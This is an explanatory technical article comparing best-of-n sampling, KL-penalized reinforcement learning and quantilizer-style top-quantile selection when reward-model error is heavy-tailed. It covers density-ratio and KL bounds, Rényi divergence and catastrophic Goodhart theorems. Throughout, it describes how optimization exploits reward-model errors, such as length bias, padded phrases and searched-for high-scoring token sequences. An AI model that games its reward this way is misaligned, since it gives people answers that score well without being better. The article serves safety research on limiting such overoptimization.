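# Best-of-n sampling, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and top-quantile selection when reward error is heavy-tailed

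## What are the three selection methods, and what is a heavy-tailed reward error?

Best-of-n sampling, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and top-quantile selection are three ways to get a language model to give answers that score higher on a learned measure of quality. Each starts with a model that can produce many different answers to a question and a second model that grades them. They differ in how they turn the grades into a new distribution of answers. The grades contain errors, so a higher grade does not always mean a better answer, and occasional enormous errors affect the three methods differently.

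### The score and its error

The base model is the language model before any selection or training on the grades. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with some randomness, so asking the same question twice usually produces two different answers. For most purposes, the base model is a probability distribution over answers. It may already have had other training. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early project at the AI company OpenAI, started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

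The grader in that project was a reward model. People read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the picks. This network gives each answer a score. If two scores differ by 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Only the differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

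This number is the proxy reward, U. It stands in for the true value, V: how good the answer really is by the standard that the reward model was meant to capture. Nobody can look V up, which is the reason that *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for training a reward model in the first place. The difference between the two is the error, X, so that

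U = V + X.

A positive X means the reward overestimates V. The equation holds by definition, because X is whatever remains after subtracting V from the reward. Assumptions are needed only to say how X is distributed and whether it depends on V.

Some error is unavoidable because a reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of answers. Stiennon and colleagues tested for the resulting mistakes and found a bias toward length. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. They also added the words "What should I do?" to summaries of stories whose writers were not asking for advice, and their smaller reward model scored the padded version higher about two times in three. RLHF Book's *Lecture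 9*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives more recent examples, such as verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

### Three ways to use the score

To see how the methods differ, suppose the base model has four equally likely answers to a question, A to D, with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rewards for A, B and C are accurate, but D's true value is 1, so its proxy reward is 2 too high.

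**Best-of-n** draws n answers from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 2 in the toy case, it returns D whenever at least one of the two draws is D, which has probability 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. Stiennon and colleagues used the method with n as high as 2,048, mainly to study the effects of optimizing hard against different measures of summary quality. They liked that it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the scale makes no difference as long as the ranking stays the same.

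A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used best-of-n to get better answers rather than to study a metric. Their system, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, answered questions by searching the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the unselected model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Best-of-n needs no further training of the language model, but it requires generating n answers to every question. It is still widely used, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call it the "default recipe" for improving a model's answers at the time of use.

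**KL-penalized RL** changes the model itself. Training pushes the model toward answers with high proxy reward, and a penalty holds it near the base model. The quantity to maximize is

(mean of U) − β × KL(new model ‖ base model),

where the coefficient β sets how much the penalty counts. A large β keeps the model close to home, and lowering β means pushing harder.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer, divide its probability under the new distribution P by its probability under the base model Q. This is the density ratio, the number of times more likely the answer has become. Then take the natural logarithm and average over answers drawn from P:

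KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the base model gives short answers 90% of the time and long ones 10%, and the new model gives each half the time. Long answers have become 5 times as likely (ln 5 = 1.61) and short ones 0.56 times as likely (ln 0.56 = −0.59). The average of these logarithms, with weight one half on each, is 0.51 nats. A model that gave only long answers would have a density ratio of 10 on every answer and a divergence of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place, which makes it possible to compare methods that otherwise have little in common.

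The penalty is older than RLHF on language models. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Natasha Jaques and colleagues took it from a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while staying close to a prior way of behaving. Their prior was a sequence model already trained on data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the penalty to language models, with a reward learned from human choices, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). One of their reasons, and the most relevant here, was that the penalty keeps the model in the range of answers where the reward model's scores are still valid. They either fixed β or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, which was 8 nats in one set of runs.

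The policy (a model regarded as a rule for acting) that exactly maximizes the penalized objective, where one exists, is called the KL-optimal policy. It multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Real training only approximates this policy. In the toy case with β = 1, the four answers get weights of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and D ends up with 64% of the probability.

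**Top-quantile selection** returns a random answer from the top fraction q of the base model's answers, ranked by proxy reward. With q = 1/2, the toy model returns C or D, each half the time. In practice, one can draw a large batch of answers and pick at random from the best-scored tenth, for example. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. She called an agent built this way a quantilizer and meant it as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action.

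MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), states the guarantee that made the proposal attractive. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. This holds whatever the costs are, including hidden ones, because no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as before. Taylor had in mind a base distribution such as the actions a human might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the same rule to the outputs of a generative model, which makes the rule an alternative to best-of-n.

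The results for the toy case are as follows.

| Answer | V | X | U | Base model | Best-of-2 | KL-optimal, β = 1 | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 19% | 9% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 31% | 24% | 50% |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 25% | 44% | 64% | 50% |
| Mean true value | | | | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

The true gain of a method is its mean true value minus the base model's, so the true gains here are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.50. We can't rank the methods by these figures, because the settings apply different amounts of pressure. The three distributions are 0.17, 0.44 and 0.69 nats from the base model.

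Stronger selection lowers the true gain in this example. Best-of-16 returns D 99% of the time and has a true gain of 0.01. Keeping only the top quarter leaves only D, with a true gain of zero, and letting β fall toward zero has the same result. All the improvement came from C, and strong selection replaces C with D, which is no better than the base model's average.

The size of the error also matters, but only for the KL-optimal policy. If the reward model overrates D by 29 instead of 2, D scores 30. The order of the answers stays the same, so the results of best-of-2 and top-half selection do too. The KL-optimal policy at β = 1, however, now returns an answer other than D only about once in a trillion times.

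### Heavy and light tails

How often a reward model makes an error like that last one depends on the upper tail of X, meaning the probability P(X > t) for large t. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0,

exp(st) × P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞.

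However slowly the exponential grows, it eventually outruns the shrinking probability. If some s > 0 keeps the product bounded, the tail is light.

The normal and Laplace distributions are light-tailed. The Laplace, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, is a borderline case because the product goes to zero for small s but grows without bound for large s. Student-t, Pareto and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. The table compares three of these distributions, each scaled to have mean zero and standard deviation 1.

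| Chance that the error exceeds | 2 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 10⁸⁸ |
| Laplace | 3.0% | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 3.8 trillion |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.0% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 38,000 |

The three error distributions give similar chances of an error above two standard deviations, with Student-t giving the lowest, but very different chances of one above ten. Someone who checked a few hundred graded answers by hand would probably be unable to tell which kind of error the reward model had. But a service that runs best-of-64 generates 5,000 answers in fewer than eighty questions, and with Student-t errors about one of those answers will be overrated by more than ten standard deviations. Best-of-64 will very likely return that answer.

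Doubling the threshold from ten units to twenty divides the Student-t probability by about 8, or 2³. This is characteristic of a Pareto-type tail, where P(X > t) is roughly proportional to t^(−ν) for large t. The exponent ν is the tail index, and for a Student-t distribution it equals the degrees of freedom, here 3. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when ν is 2 or below, and the mean is also not finite when ν is 1 or below. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, have no tail index because their tails fall faster than any power of t, though still more slowly than any exponential.

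Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one is extreme, not because both are moderately large. The proxy reward U is the sum of the value V and the error X, so a very high U may be nearly all value or nearly all error, depending on which has the heavier tail.

Strictly speaking, no language model has heavy-tailed rewards. Its answers have a maximum length and use a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them and one has the highest score. But there can still be a very large number of answers. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ different texts. "Heavy-tailed" here means that, within the range of scores that selection can reach, the errors get very large and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

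### Where the question came from

To see how true gain changes under stronger optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality improved at first, then dropped, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more carefully by using a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges, and compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

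Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa analysed the problem mathematically in a series of online posts in 2023. They modelled selection as keeping only the outcomes whose proxy reward U exceeds a threshold, and studied how the average true value V changes as the threshold rises. This is top-quantile selection with q shrinking toward zero, and the result depended on whether the error had a heavy tail. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso, they extended the analysis to KL-penalized RL in the 2024 paper. They call the bad case catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In this case, proxy reward rises without limit while true value returns to the base model's level. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears, though the model ends up no worse than it started.

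The threshold results assume that X and V are independent, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems not to hold in practice. For example, the length of a summary affects V, because it affects how much of the post the summary covers, and also affects X, because the reward model over-rewards length. Independence is still a sensible starting assumption because it isolates the effect of the tail from the other ways a reward model can go wrong. Gui and colleagues also start from it in their work on best-of-n, where they write R, ε and S for V, X and U. They sort errors into three classes, with the normal, Laplace and Student-t distributions as the standard examples. Laplace has its own class because selection under Laplace error behaves differently from selection under the other two.

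## How far can each method move from the base model?

Two measures of how far a method has moved the base model are the largest density ratio it gives any answer and the KL divergence. For best-of-n and top-quantile selection, both depend only on n or q, not on the distribution of the reward errors. KL-penalized RL controls only the KL divergence, which can stay small even when the model makes a very rare answer millions of times more likely.

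### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so we can replace each score U with its rank u = F(U), where F is the distribution function of the proxy reward under the base model. The rank is the fraction of the base model's answers that score U or less, so an answer with rank 0.99 scores at least as high as 99% of them. If scores never tie, the rank of a random answer from the base model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

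The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank. Since the base model's ranks have density 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio:

density ratio = n × u^(n−1) = n × F(U)^(n−1).

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, however high its score. It can return an answer only if one of the n draws produced it, and n draws have at most n times the chance of one draw. The ratio of the two probabilities rises with the answer's rank and reaches n at the very top, but most answers become less likely. With n = 16, only the top 17% gain probability, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

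To get the KL divergence, average the logarithm of the ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns. This is ln n plus (n − 1) times the mean of ln u. For a random rank, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the largest u and so the smallest −ln u, and the smallest of n such exponential variables has mean 1/n. The mean of ln u is therefore −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

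Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. Best-of-1,000 is still less than 6 nats from the base model.

### Top-quantile selection

Top-quantile selection gives every answer above its cutoff a density ratio of 1/q and every answer below it a ratio of zero. The log ratio is the same for every answer it returns, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q).

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived the same values for a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws answers one at a time until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction q of the base model's answers reach that score, the procedure takes 1/q draws on average. For a particular question, q is usually unknown, but the KL divergence, ln(1/q), can be estimated from the number of draws. If the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is on average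 exactly ln(1/q).

The table matches each n with the top fraction that has the same KL divergence.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio, best-of-n | Top fraction with the same KL | Its ratio, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16 | 16% | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 64 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 0.27% | 368 |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n allows a larger maximum probability ratio to the base model than top-quantile selection does, by a factor that approaches e (about 2.7) as n grows. This is because best-of-n gives more weight to higher-ranked outputs, while top-quantile selection weights all outputs above the cutoff equally.

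The two methods are still closely related, because best-of-n is top-quantile selection with a randomly chosen q. Suppose the second-best of the n draws has rank v. The winner is equally likely to have any rank between v and 1, so it is a random answer from the top 1 − v. Therefore q = 1 − v, which has a Beta(2, n−1) distribution with density n(n − 1) × q × (1 − q)^(n−2) and mean 2/(n + 1).

It is easy to check that this gives the right ratio. An answer at rank u is in the top q only if q is at least 1 − u, and its ratio is then 1/q. Averaging over q gives

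n(n − 1) × ∫ (1 − q)^(n−2) dq, from q = 1 − u to 1, which equals n × u^(n−1).

With n = 64, q averages 3.1%, but it is below 1% about 13% of the time and above 6% about 10% of the time. The average of 1/q is exactly n. Averaging a formula for the mean true value of top-quantile selection over the distribution of q gives the mean true value of best-of-n.

### When the same answer comes up twice

The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n assumes that scores never tie, but a language model has finitely many answers, and some may be quite likely. Stiennon et al. and Gao et al. used the formula as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami et al. proved that it is only an upper bound.

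Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the selected distribution approaches one that always returns the better answer, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base model. The true KL divergence can never exceed that, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula also overestimates the divergence in the earlier toy model with answers A to D, where it gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 and the true value is 1.33.

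When the highest-scoring answer is very rare, the KL divergence can level off as n grows and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues gave the best-scoring of five answers a probability of 1 in 10,000 and split the remaining probability evenly among the other four. The KL divergence levels off near ln 4 = 1.39 nats and stays there until n approaches 10,000, when the samples start to include the rare answer. It then climbs toward ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats.

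If no answer has a probability above δ under the base model, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For best-of-64 with δ equal to one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. Long answers easily have probabilities this low, but short factual ones may not. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

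For such cases they propose a tighter estimate, which uses the base probability ε of the answer that best-of-n returned. Let s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws include that answer at least once. The estimate is

(1 − s) × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + s × ln(s/ε).

For a very rare answer, s is close to zero and the estimate is close to the usual formula. For an answer that n draws almost always include, s is close to 1 and the estimate is close to ln(1/ε). In the two-answer example with n = 16, the estimate and the true value are both 0.693. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate is never too low on average. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

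Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many answers, each has a different score, and F is continuous and strictly increasing. He also extends the upper bound to rewards that score several answers equally. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore, if anything, overstate best-of-n's KL divergence and make the method look slightly worse than it is. The limits of n and 1/q on the density ratio hold with or without ties.

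### KL-penalized RL

The KL-optimal policy has density ratio exp(U/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the base model's answers. This ratio depends on the score itself, not just its rank, and it has an upper limit only if the scores do.

Normally distributed scores are a useful first case because they are light-tailed and the formulas are simple. If the scores have standard deviation σ under the base model, the KL-optimal policy shifts their distribution up by σ²/β without changing its shape, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Setting β = σ/2 gives a shift of two standard deviations and a KL divergence of 2 nats. Under the base model, about one answer in a billion scores more than six standard deviations above the mean. That threshold is only four standard deviations above the new mean, so about one answer in 31,000 now exceeds it, an increase of about 32,000 times.

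Best-of-19 has a KL divergence of about 2 nats from the base model, since ln 19 − 18/19 ≈ 2.00. It can make an answer at most 19 times more likely, so an answer with a base probability of one in a billion can reach at most 19 in a billion. Top-quantile selection reaches 2 nats when it keeps the top q = e^(−2) ≈ 13.5% of answers, which makes each of them about 7.4 times more likely.

Other policies within 2 nats go much further. Take any set of answers with total base probability p = 10^(−9), and suppose a policy raises it to a. The way to do this with the least KL divergence is to multiply every answer in the set by a/p and every other answer by (1 − a)/(1 − p). The KL divergence is then

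a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 2 and solving numerically gives a = 0.1136. To check:

- The ratio a/p is 1.136 × 10⁸, and its logarithm is 18.55.
- The first term is 0.1136 × 18.55 = 2.107.
- The second term is 0.8864 × ln 0.8864 = −0.107.
- The sum is 2.00 nats.

A one-in-a-billion event can therefore become an 11% event, about 114 million times more likely, without exceeding 2 nats. Training would not necessarily find such a policy, but it is exactly the KL-optimal policy if every answer in the set scores 18.7β higher than the rest, and the rest all score the same. A large enough reward error on a few answers can create that gap.

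This is because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the base model's, weighted by how often the new policy gives each answer. The logarithm of 114 million is only 18.5, and weighting it by 11% gives about 2. Even if the answer's base probability were one in a billion billion, a policy within 2 nats could still raise it to 5.3%, whereas best-of-19 could raise it only to 19 in a billion billion.

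In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a related example using a selection rule. Given n heavy-tailed values, the rule picks the largest with a probability proportional to 1/ln n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, a KL-based measure of how much the choice depends on the values stays bounded, but the mean of the chosen value grows without limit. The same construction works with language models. Suppose a service uses best-of-1,000,000 on a random 15.6% of requests and returns an ordinary base-model answer to the rest. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 2 nats, but the top-ranked answers are about 156,000 times more likely than under the base model.

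Some answers are so improbable under the base model that returning them even occasionally requires a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under a Llama 2 chat model. Returning it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A KL limit therefore excludes some exploits because they are extremely improbable, regardless of how much harm they do.

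### A limit on harm

Bounding the density ratio also bounds how much selection can increase expected harm. If c is a nonnegative measure of harm, its mean after selection equals the base model's mean of (density ratio × c), which is at most the largest ratio times the base model's mean of c. Expected harm is therefore at most n times the base model's under best-of-n and at most 1/q times under top-quantile selection. The second bound is Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers.

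The actual increase is often smaller. Suppose all the harm is spread evenly over the top 1% of answers by score. Best-of-64 returns an answer from that 1% about 47% of the time, so expected harm rises about 47-fold. If harm is independent of score, expected harm doesn't rise at all.

A KL limit alone does not cap how many times a policy can multiply the base model's expected harm. Suppose one answer in a billion does a billion units of harm and the others do none, so the base model's expected harm is 1. At 2 nats, top-quantile selection can raise this to at most 7.4 and best-of-n to at most 19, but some policies within the same KL limit raise it to 114 million. That last figure would be higher if the harmful answer were rarer and proportionally worse. A KL limit does bound the increase when harm has a light tail. Mroueh shows that if a quantity's tails are no heavier than those of a normal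 distribution with standard deviation σ, its mean can rise by at most σ × √(2 × KL), which is 2σ at 2 nats.

The quantilizer guarantee also has limits, one of which is that it requires a cost that is never negative, whereas reward error can go in either direction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends Taylor's result to rewards that sometimes underestimate true value, as long as they never do so by more than a fixed amount. For example, if the error averages zero under the base model and is never below −1, the mean error among the top 10% of answers is at most 9. If underestimates can be arbitrarily large, Carey shows that knowing the base model's mean error is no longer enough, because large underestimates can cancel out equally large overestimates in the average. A bound still holds for the overestimates alone, with negative errors counted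 as zero. Their mean rises at most n-fold under best-of-n sampling and 1/q-fold under top-quantile selection, even if the error is heavy-tailed, provided it has a finite mean.

The best-of-n bound is also weaker when harm depends on a combination of answers. If a model makes ten choices and uses best-of-16 for each, no single choice becomes more than 16 times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become up to 16¹⁰ times as likely, or about a trillion. The 16-fold bound still applies if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, but not if, for example, individually harmless commands together delete a database.

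### A divergence that counts large ratios more

Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL divergence and can give large density ratios much more weight. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln(mean of r^(α−1)),

where r is the density ratio P/Q and the mean is over answers drawn from the new distribution P. As Zhang and colleagues set out, it never decreases as α rises. It approaches KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. At order 2 it is the logarithm of the mean ratio, so a ratio of 114 million enters the average at full size before anyone takes a logarithm.

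For best-of-n with continuous scores, putting n × u^(n−1) into the definition gives

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × ln( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ).

Mroueh showed that the Rényi divergence formula for best-of-n, like the KL formula, becomes an upper bound when scores can tie. Its value rises from ln n − (n − 1)/n at order 1 to ln n at infinite order, a difference of less than 1 nat. For top-quantile selection, the divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, because each answer it returns is 1/q times as likely as under the base model. The table compares four policies that all have a KL divergence of 2 nats.

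| Policy | Rényi divergence, order 2 | Rényi divergence, infinite order |
|---|---|---|
| Top 13.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-19 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| KL-optimal, normal scores | 4.0 | infinite |
| One-in-a-billion event raised to 11% | 16.4 | 18.5 |

Limiting the order-2 Rényi divergence to 2 nats, instead of the KL divergence, would rule out the last two policies by a wide margin and best-of-19 by a narrow one. Best-of-14 would still be allowed. Under this limit, a policy could raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion event to at most about 1 in 12,500. That is still an 80,000-fold increase, far more than best-of-14 allows, but the maximum probability now depends heavily on how rare the event is. An event 100 times rarer could reach only a tenth of that probability. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL constraint in training with one on Rényi divergence.

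## What does keeping the top fraction by proxy score do to true value?

Top-quantile selection is the easiest of the three methods to analyse, because it treats every answer above the cutoff alike. Its effect on true value depends on one curve. Let Q(u) be the mean true value of the base model's answers at rank u, where the rank is again the fraction of answers that score no higher. (This Q is unrelated to the distribution Q in the definition of KL divergence.) The mean true value of the top fraction q is the average of the curve over the top of the ranking:

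value of the top q = (1/q) × ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − q to 1.

Raising the cutoff slightly discards the lowest-ranked answers in the selection. This raises the selection's average true value if those answers are worse than the average, and lowers it if they are better. When the curve rises and then falls, the best cutoff is therefore where Q(1 − q) equals the average above it. In the toy model with answers A to D, the curve is 0, 1, 2 and 1 over the four quarters of the ranking, so the best cutoff keeps the top half.

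Whether very strict selection raises true value depends only on the shape of the curve near u = 1.

### Why a very high score can mean little

Suppose an answer is either correct (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), the base model is right half the time, and the error X is independent of V. An answer scores 10. Either it is correct and the reward model overrated it by 9, or it is wrong and the reward model overrated it by 10. Both kinds of answer were equally common to begin with, so the odds that this one is correct are p(9)/p(10), where p is the probability density of the error. For a score s, they are

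odds of being correct = p(s − 1)/p(s).

The table gives these odds for three error distributions, each with mean zero and standard deviation √3 ≈ 1.73. The Student-t distribution has 3 degrees of freedom and scale 1. The figures are a direct calculation, not a published result.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
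| 10 | 24 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 665 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With normal error, an error of 20 is far rarer than one of 19, so an answer that scores 20 is almost certainly correct. With Student-t error, the two errors are almost equally rare, so the answer is only slightly more likely to be correct than a random one. A score of 2, by contrast, is stronger evidence of correctness under Student-t error than under normal error.

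Gui and colleagues call this mechanism "explaining away". They measure it by the slope of −ln p(t), which is how fast the log-likelihood falls, in nats per unit of error, as the error t grows. For normal error with standard deviation σ, the slope is t/σ², which grows without limit. For Laplace error with scale b, it is always 1/b. For Student-t error with scale 1, it is (ν + 1)t/(ν + t²), which is close to (ν + 1)/t for large t and so falls toward zero. A high true value is the more plausible reason for a high score when the slope is steep, but once the slope is close to zero, the score no longer helps to separate good answers from bad ones.

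Their main theorem turns this into a formula for the top of the curve. It assumes that V is bounded, that X is independent of V, and that X has a positive, reasonably smooth density whose price per unit approaches some limit λ as the error grows. Then, as u approaches 1, Q(u) approaches

mean of (V × exp(λV)) / mean of exp(λV),

where both means are over the base model's answers. There are three cases:

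- With normal error, λ is infinite and Q(u) approaches the highest value that V can take.
- With Laplace error, λ = 1/b and Q(u) approaches a plateau above the base model's mean but below the maximum. In the example above, the plateau is 0.69.
- With Student-t, Pareto or log-normal error, λ is zero and Q(u) returns to the base model's mean.

As q shrinks, the value of top-quantile selection approaches the same limit, because it averages Q over a range that closes in on u = 1. The plateau formula also gives the mean true value of a KL-optimal policy trained on V itself with β = 1/λ. So under Laplace error, even unlimited selection on the proxy reward achieves only the mean true value that a KL-optimal policy trained on V would achieve at β = b.

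Gui and colleagues also show that if the error density p is log-concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, stricter selection never lowers Q(u), whatever the distribution of V. For any other error density that meets their smoothness conditions, they show that Q(u) falls somewhere for some two-valued V. Heavy-tailed densities are never log-concave.

The plateau can begin early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a case where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, their formula gives a mean true value of 0.90 for the top 10% of answers, and the same for the top 1% or the top 0.001%. A stricter cutoff doesn't raise the mean because the distribution of true value is the same at every score above 1.

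A small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to put a reward model in the third case. Gui and colleagues prove that if most errors are normal but a fixed fraction, however small, come from a Pareto-type distribution, the mean true value of the selected answers returns to the base model's mean as selection gets stricter. The size of the fraction only affects how strict selection must be before this happens. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has such an error. Keeping the top tenth makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, so these answers can make up at most 1% of the selection, but they could make up all of the top 0.1%.

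This makes the problem hard to detect from mild selection. Gui and colleagues suggest taking answers known to be wrong and plotting the logarithm of the fraction that score above t against t. V is constant for these answers, so the plot shows the tail of the error. The curve keeps getting steeper under normal error, approaches a straight line under Laplace error and flattens out under heavy-tailed error. The method requires enough wrong answers for the plot to reach the part of the tail that selection will use.

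### When true value has no upper limit

A bounded V suits tasks with a right answer, but in other settings a few answers may be vastly better than the rest. Two theorems by Kwa and colleagues cover this case. They concern the mean of V among answers with U above a threshold t, and assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

The first theorem (Theorem 5 in their paper) states that this mean returns to the base model's mean as t grows, which is catastrophic Goodhart, under two further conditions:

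- X is subexponential, meaning that for two independent draws of X, P(X₁ + X₂ > t)/P(X > t) approaches 2. In other words, the sum is very large only when one of the two draws is. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but Pareto and log-normal distributions satisfy it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches zero.

The proof compares answers by their chance of passing the threshold. An answer with true value v passes if X > t − v, so selection multiplies its probability by a factor proportional to

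w(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t).

Catastrophic Goodhart occurs if w(v) is close to 1 for nearly all the answers that matter. To show this, Kwa and colleagues choose a distance h that grows with t, but slowly, and divide the possible values of V into four ranges:

1. **V below −h.** These answers are rare in the base model and have w(v) below 1, so they contribute little.
2. **V between −h and h.** The tail of X is so flat that shifting the threshold by h barely changes the chance of passing it. Here w(v) is close to 1, and the distribution of V stays almost as it was.
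3. **V between h and t − h.** Passing the threshold now requires both V and X to be fairly large. For subexponential errors this is much rarer than a single huge X, so the range contributes almost nothing even though V may be large.
4. **V above t − h.** These answers can pass almost on true value alone. The condition on the tail of V makes them so rare that their contribution also vanishes.

Only the second range survives, and it contains nearly all of the base model's distribution, so the mean returns to where it started.

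If X and V both have Pareto-type tails, the condition on V requires its tail index to exceed that of X by more than 1, so a slightly lighter tail is not enough. Suppose X has index 3 and V has index 3.5. Among answers scoring above t, the fraction whose score comes from a huge V and not from a huge X shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.5). But V is about t or more in those answers, so their contribution to the mean grows in proportion to t^0.5. Mean true value therefore rises without limit even though an ever-larger share of the selected answers are no better than the base model's, which would make the mean a misleading summary for a user who gets one answer.

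The second theorem (Theorem 6) covers light-tailed error. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows and V has no upper limit, the mean of V among the selected answers grows without limit. Normally distributed error meets the first condition. To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues pick any level c and note that answers with V below c need at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold than answers with V above c + 1. As the threshold rises, the chance of that extra unit approaches zero, so almost all the selected answers have V above c. Since c can be any number, the mean of V grows without limit.

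Laplace error satisfies neither theorem's conditions, because P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) settles at a constant between 0 and 1, so the outcome depends on the distribution of V. If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has standard deviation √3, mean true value levels off at 0.82 under Laplace error as the kept fraction shrinks. It rises without limit under normal error, because an answer with score s then has a mean true value of s/4.

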